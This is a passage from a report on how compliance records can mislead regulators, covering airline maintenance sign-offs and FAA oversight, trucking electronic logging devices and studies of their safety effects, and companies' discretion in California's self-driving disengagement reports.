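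The aircraft could be unsafe even if both entries were true. The second shift may have recorded exactly what its gauge showed, but the NTSB found that the measuring method was unreliable and that the airline's home-made tool did not meet the manufacturer's specification. The mechanic in San Francisco may have applied grease and believed the job was done. The greasing schedule was also at fault, because a mechanic could follow it, sign truthfully and still leave the screw dry for too long. Alaska greased the assembly every 500 flight hours in 1987, but by 1996 it had extended the interval, with the FAA's approval, to eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours.

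Before the crash, a lead mechanic at the Oakland base reported that supervisors were signing for work that nobody had done, and federal investigators began looking into it. Prosecutors closed the case in 2003 without bringing charges. Even if the allegations were true, honest signatures would not have corrected the greasing interval or the measuring tool. To find those problems, the FAA would have had to examine how the airline set its intervals and chose its tools.

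### Overseeing the airline's system

FAA inspectors had traditionally worked through a set number of checks on aircraft, crews and paperwork. Before the 1996 crash, they had inspected ValuJet more than most airlines but paid little attention to the contractors who did its heavy maintenance. The FAA inspector who oversaw ValuJet's maintenance never completed an inspection of SabreTech, one of these contractors, and left one visit after about three hours to attend to other business.

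In 1998 the FAA introduced the Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS) at ten of the largest US airlines. Inspectors were to examine whether an airline's procedures were well designed and worked in practice, rather than count inspections, and then use the data to decide where to look next. On one ATOS questionnaire, inspectors answered yes or no to whether the airline's manual included an instruction that a certificated mechanic must sign the release, and explained any "no" answer.

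At SabreTech, this approach might have caught problems that a check of finished aircraft would miss, such as the lack of a consistent procedure for handing over work between shifts. But as Power warned, it could still end up testing paperwork. An airline's manual can assign the signature to the right person even if that person signs for work nobody did.

The Transportation Department's inspector general supported the idea of ATOS but repeatedly criticised how FAA carried it out. A 2002 report found that FAA had not trained inspectors well enough in risk analysis or given them consistent guidance. In 2005 the inspector general reported that inspectors had not completed 26% of their planned ATOS inspections, and that half of the missed inspections were in areas where FAA had already identified a risk.

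A case at Southwest Airlines exposed the same weakness. A 2004 FAA order required airlines to regularly inspect parts of the fuselage on older Boeing 737s for fatigue cracks. In March 2007 Southwest told the FAA that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft, which had since made nearly 60,000 flights. It made the report under a programme that spared airlines a fine if they disclosed a violation and stopped it at once. Southwest said it had stopped, but it flew the aircraft on 1,451 more flights over the next nine days. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline's maintenance knew about these flights and let them continue. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in six.

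Southwest found in its own records that it had missed the inspections, but its statement that the violation had stopped was false. This became public because two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress, which held hearings in April 2008. One of the inspectors had warned for years about how Southwest tracked its compliance with safety orders. The inspector general found that FAA had not reviewed that tracking system since 1999, and that 21 key ATOS inspections of Southwest were at least five years overdue when the airline made its disclosure. FAA sought a $10.2 million fine and settled for $7.5 million. Southwest maintained that the flights had been safe, because other inspections overlapped with the ones it had missed.

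After the hearings were announced, the FAA checked compliance with safety orders across the industry. At American Airlines, mechanics had recorded work on wiring in the wheel wells of MD-80s as complete. Inspectors found that details such as the spacing of the wire ties did not match the order, and in April 2008 American cancelled more than 3,000 flights to redo the work. The airline insisted that the aircraft had never been unsafe. In 2010 the FAA proposed to fine American $24.2 million, more than twice what it had first sought from Southwest for missing the crack inspections.

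## Electronic logging devices and their measured effects, 2012 to 2021

In 2011, the appeals court in Chicago struck down the 2010 recorder rule. The next year, Congress ordered FMCSA to require engine-connected recorders, now called electronic logging devices (ELDs), in trucks. The new mandate covered most drivers who had to keep a log, not just those at carriers that had failed an audit.

### The 2015 rule and its deadlines

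FMCSA (2015) published the electronic logging device rule in December 2015 and gave carriers until 18 December 2017 to fit the devices. Enforcement was light and uneven for the first few months. Dills reports in *Not so calm before the ELD storm* that from 1 April 2018 inspectors could order a driver without a required device out of service. Carriers that already used older electronic recorders, built to a 1988 standard, could keep them until December 2019.

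Drivers could keep paper logs if they needed a log on no more than eight days in any 30, drove a truck older than model year 2000, or were delivering a vehicle that was itself the cargo. Short-haul drivers who used time cards had never needed logs and did not need an ELD. Congress also gave livestock haulers repeated waivers, because they travel long distances and each stop can harm the animals. The Congressional Research Service noted that the mandate did not change the limits on hours, so complaints about its cost suggest that some operators had routinely broken those limits.

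### How the device works

An ELD monitors whether the engine is on, whether the truck is moving, how many miles it has covered and how many hours the engine has run. It gets this data from the engine control module, the truck's onboard computer, often through the port that mechanics use to diagnose faults. While the truck is moving, the device logs driving time for whoever has signed in. Once the truck has been still for five minutes, the device prompts the driver to choose a status. If the driver does not respond within a minute, the device changes the status to "on duty, not driving".

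The device records the truck's location whenever the driver changes status, whenever the engine starts or stops, and every hour on the road. Inspectors see the location only to within about a mile. FMCSA did not require live tracking, although carriers may add it for their own use.

If a driver tries to avoid the log by not signing in, the device stores the trip under an "unidentified driver" profile and shows a warning about the unassigned time to the next person who signs in. Under section 395.32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), that person must accept the time or state that it belongs to someone else. The carrier must then assign any trips still unassigned to a driver or explain why it cannot.

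Drivers can correct their logs, but they must give a reason for each change, and the device keeps the original entry. Drivers cannot shorten driving time that the device recorded automatically. A carrier can propose a correction, which takes effect only if the driver confirms it and certifies the log again. Anyone who edits a log needs a personal login, so each change is recorded under the name of the person who made it.

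At a roadside inspection, the driver sends the log to the inspector over the internet, or locally by Bluetooth or USB stick. If neither works, the driver can show the log on a screen or a printout. According to *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (FMCSA, 2023), the inspector's software then draws a grid of duty statuses, lists every event and flags possible violations. Digital certificates identify the source of the file and help detect tampering. If the inspector finds no violation, FMCSA does not keep the data.

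These features make a log harder to alter after the event. They do less for the entries that people still make by hand.

| Part of the log | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|
| Driving time, miles, engine hours | The device, from the engine |
| Date, time and location | The device |
| Which driver is at the wheel | The person who signs in |
| Off duty, sleeper berth, on duty but not driving | The driver |
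| Personal use of the truck, or moves within a yard | The driver, if the carrier allows the setting |
| Reasons for corrections | The driver or carrier |

The invented driver from the paper-log era hid four hours at a warehouse and the twelfth hour of driving. An ELD would record that last hour as driving, so an inspector would see 12 hours against a limit of 11. The driver could still hide the wait as easily as before by entering it as sleeper-berth time, because the device would show only that the truck was parked near the warehouse. The recorded working day would still begin after the wait, so the driver could continue for an hour past the end of the legal day without an apparent violation.

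The driver could also mark the last hour as personal use, if the carrier had enabled that setting. The hour would then not count as driving, and the device would leave some fields blank and record locations only to within about ten miles. This would be a false entry if the driver was taking a load to a customer, but the device cannot detect why the truck is moving.

FMCSA acknowledged that auditors would still need supporting documents to check time on duty but not driving. Yet it capped the number carriers had to keep at eight for each driver's working day, where there had been no limit before. Drivers who stayed on paper also had to keep their toll receipts, but drivers with ELDs did not. This made sense for driving time, which the engine data now covered, but it did not help auditors check hours spent at a warehouse.

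### Self-certification

Carriers could use only devices on a public list kept by FMCSA. To get a device listed, its maker registered on the agency's website and declared that the device met the technical standard. FMCSA did not test the devices before carriers bought them.

FMCSA wrote a test for the devices, but its *Electronic Logging Device (ELD) Test Plan and Procedures* (2015) explains that makers could instead use any method they considered suitable. If FMCSA investigated a device, it would run its own procedures and give the maker a chance to fix any fault before removing the product from the list.

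Self-certification let makers bring many products to market quickly, some for a few dollars a month. But a listing showed carriers only that the maker had certified its own device. Engine data had replaced the driver's word about driving time, but inspectors now had to rely on the maker's word that the device recorded the data correctly and blocked improper edits. FMCSA later had to remove many devices from the list.

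### The privacy challenge

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which had defeated the 2010 rule in the Seventh Circuit, challenged the new rule in the same court with two drivers. The court rejected all of their arguments on 31 October 2016, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

The challengers' main constitutional argument was that compulsory recording of a driver's time and location was an unreasonable search or seizure under the Fourth Amendment, a question the court had left open in 2011. The judges held that even if it was a search or seizure, it was reasonable. Trucking is one of a few closely regulated industries that the government may inspect without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest and a real need for the inspections, and its rules must limit what inspectors can do.

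The association also argued that the devices were not automatic enough. Congress had defined an ELD as a device capable of recording a driver's duty status "accurately and automatically", but drivers still entered all their non-driving time by hand. The court accepted FMCSA's view that the law allowed this. The two complaints conflicted, because a device that could tell sleeping from loading would have to observe the driver inside the cab.

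Harassment, the issue that had defeated the 2010 rule, no longer helped the challengers. The 2015 rule bans carriers from using ELD data to push a driver into breaking the hours limits or driving while ill or tired. It also requires that drivers be able to mute the device's alerts while in the sleeper berth. But to fine a carrier for harassment, FMCSA must first show that the driver committed the underlying violation. If a dispatcher presses a tired driver who has legal hours left, the agency must therefore show that the driver was too tired to drive, and it has no test for that.

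### Evidence from carriers that chose recorders

Before the mandate, FMCSA paid for a study of carriers already using electronic recorders. In *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-service Recorders* (2014), Hickman, Camden and colleagues at Virginia Tech compared heavy trucks with and without recorders at 11 carriers. The data covered 82,943 crashes and 15.6 billion miles. They accounted for the year, the carrier, other safety equipment and whether the truck worked long-haul or regional routes.

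Trucks with recorders had 11.7% fewer crashes per mile. They also had a 53% lower rate of driving-hours violations and a 49% lower rate of other hours violations. Hickman and colleagues concluded that recorders had a clear safety benefit.

The more detailed results are less convincing. The rate of preventable crashes was only 5.1% lower with recorders, a smaller difference than for crashes overall. If recorders work by keeping tired drivers off the road, the difference should be largest for crashes the driver could have avoided. Fatigue-related crashes, and the more serious crashes that carriers must report to the government, showed no statistically significant difference. Hickman and colleagues attribute this to small numbers, which is plausible but leaves the link between recorders and fatigue untested. The figures on violations also rest on only 970 cases, about one for every 231 years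 of truck operation.

Hickman and colleagues acknowledged that their sample leaned toward larger for-hire carriers, which made it a poor match for the firms the mandate would affect most. The OOIDA Foundation, which belongs to the association that fought the mandate in court, objected in its *Review of FMCSA's Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of EHSRs* (2018) that they had sought out carriers running trucks both with and without recorders and had approached selected firms directly. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because comparing trucks within one carrier removes many differences in management and pay. But a carrier that agrees to share its crash data is probably not typical, and one that buys recorders by choice may also plan its routes around legal hours. Buying a recorder to comply with the law does not give an owner-operator a dispatcher or planning department to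 do that work.

### What happened when the mandate took effect

The mandate let researchers study carriers that had not adopted the devices voluntarily. *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019) used federal data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from 1 January 2017 to 1 September 2018. The research later appeared in the *Journal of Operations Management*.

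Scott and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to separate the mandate's effect on crashes from the effects of weather, the economy and the number of trucks on the road, which also changed. They compared the change in small carriers' crashes after December 2017 with the change over the same period at eight of the largest carriers, which the mandate barely affected because they had installed ELDs years earlier. If small carriers would have followed the same trend as these eight without the mandate, any difference between the two changes is an effect of the mandate.

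Scott and colleagues give the main figures in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (MH&L News). They counted false logs, missing logs and driving beyond the daily limit as intentional hours violations.

| | Independent owner-operators | Carriers with 2 to 6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional hours violations | Down from 10.6% of inspections to 6.0% | Down | Few before or after |
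| Accidents per week | Up 11.6% | Up by a similar amount | Slightly down, not statistically significant |
| Unsafe-driving violations per week | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |

The best-supported finding is that hours violations fell. Among owner-operators, the rate dropped to 8.0% during the months of light enforcement and to 6.0% after April 2018, as penalties increased. Changes in how inspectors recorded violations probably made the fall look smaller than it was. From April 2018, a driver with an honest paper log but no ELD could receive the same citation as a driver with no log, which would have raised the recorded rate.

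Some violations remained even under strict enforcement. Scott and colleagues suggested that drivers still had a financial reason to break the rules because inspectors rarely stopped them. Another possible explanation is that drivers enter some of their hours by hand.

The crash results are harder to interpret. Scott and colleagues concluded that accidents at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large ones, and may have risen. They did not conclude that the mandate caused an 11.6% rise in accidents. Balthrop went further in the University of Arkansas statement *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, saying that the increase in speeding and unsafe driving had probably caused more accidents. The statement also reports a 9% rise in accidents for carriers with two to 20 trucks.

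In the first eight months of 2017, inspectors recorded an average of 248 unsafe-driving violations a week by owner-operators. If these violations had grown by 6.5%, as they did at large carriers, the average would have been about 264 in the same months of 2018. It was 356, about 35% more than expected. The University of Arkansas summary of the journal article gives an estimated increase of 26% for carriers with a single truck, and a 43% fall in their hours violations.

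### Did drivers speed to save time?

Scott and colleagues proposed that drivers who could no longer hide extra hours drove faster in the hours they were allowed. Drivers paid by the mile earn less under an enforced limit on hours unless they cover more miles per hour.

The paper log let the invented driver average 55 miles per hour and hide a long day instead of speeding. With an ELD, the driver has to actually average 60 miles per hour to cover the same 660 miles in 11 recorded hours. If the driver also recorded the four-hour warehouse wait honestly, the 14-hour working day would leave ten hours for the trip, and the average would have to be 66.

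Unsafe driving rose most among the owner-operators and least at the large carriers that already had ELDs, which fits this account. Large carriers can also save time in a way that small ones often can't, by leaving spare trailers at a customer's site so that drivers can swap trailers instead of waiting for one to be loaded. The Congressional Research Service independently cites an estimate that delays at loading docks raise the risk of crashes, partly because drivers speed to make up the lost miles. By one estimate, those delays cost the average driver $1,300 to $1,500 a year.

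Freight prices also support the speeding explanation. Before the mandate, carriers drove more when prices were high and less when prices fell. A later study by Miller, Scott and Brent Williams suggests that ELDs curtailed this response to prices, according to the University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD mandate affected trucking prices*. If so, the limits on hours had become a real constraint, as the speeding explanation requires.

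The most serious alternative explanation is that small carriers drove more miles in 2018. Scott and colleagues compared numbers of accidents, which rise with miles driven even if each mile is as safe as before. They adjusted for total freight volumes, using an index of shipments, and for new carriers, using federal registrations. Neither measure shows how many miles small carriers drove compared with large ones. If small firms took a larger share of the extra freight in 2018, the adjustments would miss part of the increase in their driving.

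Changes in policing could also have raised the count of unsafe-driving violations. Scott and colleagues adjusted for the number of inspections of carriers of each size, but this does not account for differences between inspections. FMCSA reported that officers spend less time reading electronic logs and can turn to other safety matters. Officers inspecting large carriers would have been saving that time for years, so any extra attention to driving might have fallen mainly on small carriers. This is unlikely to explain most of the rise in speeding violations, because an officer usually sees a truck speeding before stopping it.

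A third possibility is that the hours limits had little to do with most crashes, in which case accidents might have stayed level even if nobody drove faster. The National Academies' *Analysis of Carrier-Level Safety Data* (2024) offers some support for a weak link between hours violations and crashes. It covered 1,365 carriers with at least 100 trucks between 2009 and 2022. Carriers that used only leased owner-operators had 32% more hours violations than those with only employee drivers, but about 5% fewer injury crashes. Drivers' experience, which the analysis could not measure, may account for the difference. A weak link would explain why accidents did not fall, but not why unsafe driving rose.

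Steve Bryan, the chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed that the rise had occurred. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he reported a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry in the eight months after 1 April 2018, compared with the eight months before. He attributed the decrease to drivers slowing down because many ELDs come with systems that report a truck's speed to the carrier.

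Both results could be correct. Bryan looked at the whole industry, in which large fleets do much of the driving, and an owner-operator has no back office to report to. Bryan also had no comparison group, compared a spring-to-autumn period with one that included the winter, and counted the first months of the mandate as part of the "before" period. Later federal data gives Bryan little support. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% through 2023, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*, but so much else changed in those years that the rise is also weak evidence for the opposing result.

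Speeding to save time is therefore the best available explanation for how small carriers behaved in 2018, but it has not been established. A firmer test would compare the actual speeds and mileage of the same trucks before and after they received an ELD. The study also ended less than nine months after the mandate began, and since then drivers and customers may have adjusted their schedules, or carriers may have raised pay for waiting time.

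### The official forecast

When FMCSA adopted the rule, it forecast that ELDs would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths each year. The agency assumed that better compliance with the hours rules would mean fewer tired drivers and therefore fewer crashes. There is good evidence that compliance improved, but Scott and colleagues found no evidence that crashes fell among the carriers whose compliance improved most.

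National death totals cannot show whether the mandate saved lives. According to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*, crashes involving large trucks killed 4,906 people in 2017, 5,006 in 2018 and 5,032 in 2019. Opponents of the mandate can point to this increase, but a saving of 26 lives would be only about 0.5% of the 2017 total. Other causes could easily have hidden a saving that small, since deaths rose by 100 in the mandate's first year and by 876 between 2020 and 2021. Overdrive's *ELDs and highway safety* (2022) has the same problem. It compared crash totals for the four years before the mandate with the four years after it and found an increase.

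FMCSA did not claim to have confirmed its forecast. It reported to Congress in 2023 that the share of driver inspections finding a breach of the main hours limits fell by roughly a third, from 1.19% in December 2017 to about 0.77% in December 2021. These rates are far below the 10.6% that Scott and colleagues found for owner-operators, because they cover all drivers and leave out false and missing logs. The agency said that other events had made the effect of ELDs on crashes difficult to isolate. It had relaxed the hours rules in September 2020, suspended them for some loads during the pandemic, and opened a national database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations.

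The economic case for the rule depended much less on crashes than the public argument did. At its preferred 7% discount rate, FMCSA expected annual benefits of $3,010 million, of which only $572 million came from preventing crashes. The remaining $2,438 million came from savings on paperwork, since drivers would no longer fill in grids and mail them to the office. Annual costs were $1,836 million. By these figures, the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if the rule had prevented no crashes, provided it did not cause too many additional ones.

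The September 2020 changes to the hours-of-service rules made later comparisons even harder. FMCSA's *Effects of the 2020 Hours-of-Service Regulations Report to Congress* (2026) compared safety data from before and after the changes. Overdrive's *FMCSA to Congress* reported that hours violations rose significantly, while crashes and deaths stayed mostly flat. CCJ's *FMCSA stops short of saying 2020 HOS changes caused more crashes* (2026) reported that inspectors also found more serious hours violations after crashes, but FMCSA could not establish that the new rules were the cause.

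More basic evidence was also missing. In 2011 FMCSA committed to analysing how crash risk changes with each hour a driver spends at the wheel, but in April 2026 it was still preparing to collect the data.

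## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

From 2014 until April 2026, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to tell the state each year how many miles the cars had driven themselves and how many disengagements they had, meaning times the self-driving mode switched off because of a failure or a safety need. A company broke no rule by having many disengagements, unlike a truck driver who exceeds the hours limit. But the state published the reports, and journalists used them to rank companies. Each company also had considerable freedom to decide which disengagements to count.

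### Why the state wanted reports

A 2012 law required the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write safety rules for self-driving cars. No federal standard covered the technology, and the legislature did not want to interrupt tests already under way. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted the rules. A company needed a permit, proof that it could pay $5 million in damages, and a trained test driver behind the wheel who could take over at any time. It also had to keep data on disengagements and send the DMV a yearly summary.

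The California DMV later considered making companies hire independent testers to assess the cars' driving, but dropped the idea because it could not write pass/fail criteria that all testers would use, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017). Yearly reports avoided this problem because the DMV could ask how testing had gone without deciding how well a car had to drive.

The DMV has since described the reports as a way to learn about each company's operations. It warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

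### What counted as a disengagement

Under the 2014 definition, a company had to report that the self-driving mode had switched off if "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or if "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to switch the mode off and "take immediate manual control".

The rule did not explain how to tell when safe operation requires a takeover. Suppose a test driver sees a cyclist ahead, is not sure that the car has noticed, and brakes. The car might have slowed down by itself a moment later. The company reports a disengagement only if it decides that the driver had to step in. The DMV could not easily check that decision, because the company sent it a summary and kept the sensor data.

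The California DMV has given conflicting explanations of the rule. When it adopted the definition of a disengagement in 2014, it said it wanted to make sure that companies "are not reporting each common or routine disengagement". Waymo, the self-driving company that began as a Google project, quoted this explanation in its filing for 2016. But when the DMV explained why it was replacing the reports in 2026, it said the old rule had required companies to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that relied on the 2014 explanation would have left out many events that the later one includes.

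For example, a hypothetical company's cars drive 100,000 miles in a city, and its test drivers take control 50 times. The company considers 10 of these takeovers relevant to safety and the other 40 precautionary.

| What the company does | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every takeover | 50 | 2,000 |
| Counts only the ten it considers safety-relevant | 10 | 10,000 |
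| Counts every takeover, but moves 80,000 of the miles to freeways | 18 | 5,556 |
| Counts every takeover, but persuades drivers to skip half of the precautionary ones | 30 | 3,333 |

The third row is based on one takeover per 10,000 miles on freeways, which gives eight takeovers on freeways and ten in the city. The technology is the same in all four rows, and none includes a false entry. In the last row, the company's figure improves because its drivers are less careful.

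Companies had to give the type of road for each disengagement, but they reported miles only as a monthly total for each car. Readers therefore could not work out how often a company's cars disengaged per mile on city streets or on freeways, so they could not correct for easier roads when comparing companies.

In 2017 the DMV proposed asking for more detail, including whether each disengagement was related to safety and what kind of incident the takeover had prevented. Neither item appears in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the section of the California Code of Regulations in force in 2024. That section required companies to describe the causes in plain language and to state whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. The DMV first published who or what initiated each disengagement in the reports for 2020, according to The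 Robot Report.

### Driving that companies did not have to report

The reports covered only tests on California's public roads. Companies could leave out simulations and driving on private test tracks or in other states. They could also leave out tests of driver-assistance systems that need constant human supervision (those below Level 3 on a standard scale of automation).

Under this last exemption, the miles that Tesla's customers drove with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, did not count. For the period to November 2015, the company reported that it had had no disengagements and gave no other data, as Dixit and colleagues noted in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). For the next year it reported a small number of miles and frequent software failures, probably from tests of a more experimental car.

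Companies also stopped reporting disengagements for cars that moved from a testing permit to a deployment permit, which companies needed to charge passengers. The figures therefore left out cars once they were good enough for paid service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that this exemption lasted until the DMV abolished the reports.

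### Choices that companies documented

Waymo openly left routine disengagements out of its reports. Its cars switched in and out of self-driving mode many times a day, and it cited the DMV's explanation as its reason for not reporting every switch.

Google also used simulation to judge takeovers. Brad Templeton, a commentator on self-driving cars, wrote in *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* (2017) that after a disengagement, engineers simulated what would probably have happened if the driver had not taken over. If the simulated car touched something, Google treated the event as a real incident. Templeton wrote that such incidents were rarer than the disengagements in the reports, so the company was also reporting disengagements that led to no simulated collision. In 2016 its cars drove about 5,000 miles per reported disengagement, while Google had earlier claimed up to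 83,000 miles between simulated collisions.

Simulation can separate a takeover made out of nervousness from one that prevented a crash. But the result depends on how the simulated cyclist or driver reacts, and the company builds the simulation. An outsider without the sensor data could not repeat it.

Apple changed how it counted disengagements in the middle of a reporting period. It explained the change in a December 2018 letter to the DMV, which AppleInsider quoted. Apple told its test drivers to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone or an approaching emergency vehicle. The software also handed back control whenever it detected an error. Apple counted all of these events until July 2018, when it began counting only "Important Disengagements", meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation.

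| | April 2017 to June 2018 | July to November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in self-driving mode | 24,604 | 56,135 |
| Takeovers by drivers | 40,198 | Not given |
| Disengagements by software | 36,359 | Not given |
| Important Disengagements | Not given | 28 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 0.3 | 2,005 |

The reported figure improved more than 6,000-fold. Better software may explain some of the improvement, but there is no way to tell how much because Apple did not give a full count for the second period. In two of the 28 important disengagements, other motorists hit Apple's cars.

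MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) compared the new figure with one disengagement every 1.1 miles on the full count. The 1.1-mile figure appears to mix the two methods, because the letter's numbers for the first period come to about three disengagements per mile. MacRumors also pointed out that each company decided what to report, so Apple might have ranked much higher if its rivals had used a similar threshold.

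Apple told the DMV that it expected to keep using the narrower count, but it reported one disengagement every 118 miles for 2019 and one every 145 miles for 2020, according to Fortune (2021). Either Apple widened its count again or its cars did far worse than in late 2018. Fortune took the change from 118 to 145 as a sign of better technology, but Apple's counts of 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles and then 130 in 18,805 are too small to support that. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap that large would still occur by chance nearly one time in five.

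Some companies reported their disengagements but described the causes in terms few readers could understand. In 2018 the DMV got eight companies, including Waymo and Cruise, to clarify their reports for 2017. Waymo explained that "perception discrepancies", which it had listed among its most common causes, meant that a component such as a camera or radar had failed to detect an object correctly. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry, accused the companies of hiding behind jargon.

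The DMV was stricter about missing reports. In February 2021 it suspended the permit of Kaizr, which had tested on public roads without filing a report.

### Choices that critics suspected

The evidence for other accusations is much weaker. Templeton complained that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, had labelled most of its 2016 disengagements as "planned" and had not listed the unplanned ones. If Cruise did leave out unplanned disengagements that met the definition, that was omission rather than gaming. But Templeton inferred this from the filing and did not have Cruise's own data.

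The rule was also unclear about planned disengagements. Switching the system off as part of a test is neither a failure nor a response to danger, so it seems to fall outside the definition. But companies had to state whether each disengagement resulted from "a planned test". So one company could reasonably report planned disengagements while another left them out.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, made a broader accusation in January 2020. Vogt wrote that companies kept disengagements down by choosing their demonstration routes carefully and avoiding areas with many cyclists and pedestrians, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Vogt had inside knowledge of the industry but also had a reason to belittle rivals' figures, and the passages Jalopnik quoted named no company. The law firm Fenwick likewise argued that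 the metric rewarded testing in easier conditions. That is a sound point about incentives, but it does not establish that any company chose its roads for this reason, because early-stage cars should be tested on easy roads for safety anyway.

The same goes for testing outside California. Templeton reported that many teams did much of their testing in other states or on private tracks. They could have gone there for many reasons, including weather, cost and the location of their engineers. Waymo tested elsewhere too, although it drove 97% of the miles that companies reported in California for 2016.

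### What researchers learned from the filings

Researchers used the reports heavily because they were among the few public data on self-driving cars. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, analysed filings from 2014 to 2017 to examine how often disengagements happened, what triggered them and how far cars drove on average before a failure. They called the data "fragmented" and identified several shortcomings in the regulations.

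The 2014 rule required companies to report how quickly the test driver took control after an alert. Dixit and colleagues found that only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times in the first filings. Other companies wrote entries such as "less than one second", which could not be used to study reaction times.

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) covers 144 cars that had driven 1,116,605 miles in self-driving mode. The companies had reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. That averages about one disengagement every 210 miles, but hardly any of the companies were close to that rate. Waymo drove most of the miles and had few disengagements, while other companies had many in far fewer miles. In the first year of reports, according to Collision Repair Magazine, Mercedes-Benz listed 1,031 disengagements in 1,738 miles, or one every 1.7 miles,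 and Volkswagen listed 260 in 10,416 miles, or one every 40.

In a later study of far more disengagements, *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) found that people started more of them than the cars did. When the car's system started one, the cause was usually a planning problem or a hardware or software discrepancy. Disengagements started by the car were more likely than those started by people to happen on ordinary streets and roads.

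Boggs and colleagues covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, according to a review of earlier work in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* (2025). That is about 1,290 disengagements per crash, compared with about 127 in the data that Banerjee and colleagues used. This tenfold growth in a few years suggests that disengagements are not a steady guide to crash risk. Much of the growth probably came from the way a few companies counted. Apple's full count up to June 2018 was 76,557 disengagements, or nearly half of the larger dataset if Boggs and colleagues included them all.

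Trends are also hard to interpret because people start a large share of disengagements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the disengagement rate can fall as test drivers come to trust a car, even if its software stays the same. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites earlier research that found disengagements started by the car fell as companies gained experience, while the rate of takeovers by drivers stayed high.

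Researchers were still working out what caused disengagements a decade after the rule began. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used the California reports to draw up what it called an initial typology of causes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* explains that the causes were hard to identify partly because the DMV collected companies' short reasons for each disengagement but not the test logs needed to find the underlying fault.

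### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Disengagements attracted attention partly because serious crashes are too rare to count in a test programme. On US roads, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. Suppose a self-driving car is exactly as dangerous as that. The chance that it drives N million miles without a death is

e^(−N/100).

A car only as safe as a human driver could, by luck, drive N million miles without a death. At a human rate of one death per 100 million miles, the chance of this is e^(−N/100). To be 95% confident that a car is safer than human drivers, this chance should be no more than 5%. Solving e^(−N/100) = 0.05 gives N ≈ 300, so the car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death.

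Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made this calculation in 2016 with a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Measuring a car's death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing it is below the human rate, would take close to 10 billion miles.

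The 1.1 million miles that Banerjee and colleagues studied are about 0.4% of the 300 million. All companies together logged 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. At that rate, reaching 300 million would take 33 years, and any software tested at the start would be long out of date by then.

Disengagements can be measured in a much shorter test than deaths because they are more common. If a company records 50 in 100,000 miles, chance variation in that count is only about 14%. But a precise disengagement rate helps predict deaths only if the two are linked in a known and stable way. The tenfold change in the ratio of disengagements to crashes suggests that they are not. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an accurate count of an event may not show which system is safer. Comparing systems by their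 disengagements also requires similar roads, a shared definition and a known number of miles.

Injuries and minor collisions are more common than deaths, so researchers can compare their rates after fewer miles. They still need a benchmark for human drivers on the same kind of roads, and California's disengagement reports did not provide one.

### From report to ranking

Digital Trends acknowledged in its article on the 2018 reports that the DMV did not grade companies, but it equated the lowest disengagement rate with "the best performance" and placed Waymo first, Cruise second and Apple last of the 48 companies that filed. MacRumors made the same judgement in its headline *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019), before Apple's explanation was public.

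Companies helped turn the reports into a contest. In February 2019 Waymo published a chart of its falling disengagement rate and announced that the rate had halved to one per 11,017 miles (Waymo, 2019). It said the state's reports helped in understanding "how well a self-driving car is doing its job". According to Reuters, Waymo said a year later that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" and did not distinguish its performance from its rivals'. Cruise and the start-up Aurora had also criticised the metric.

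Aurora reported more than ten disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2019, so it had an obvious interest in discrediting the metric. Waymo and Cruise reported fewer than 0.1, and their objections carry more weight because the metric made them look good. By then, though, it no longer set Waymo far apart, because Cruise had nearly caught up.

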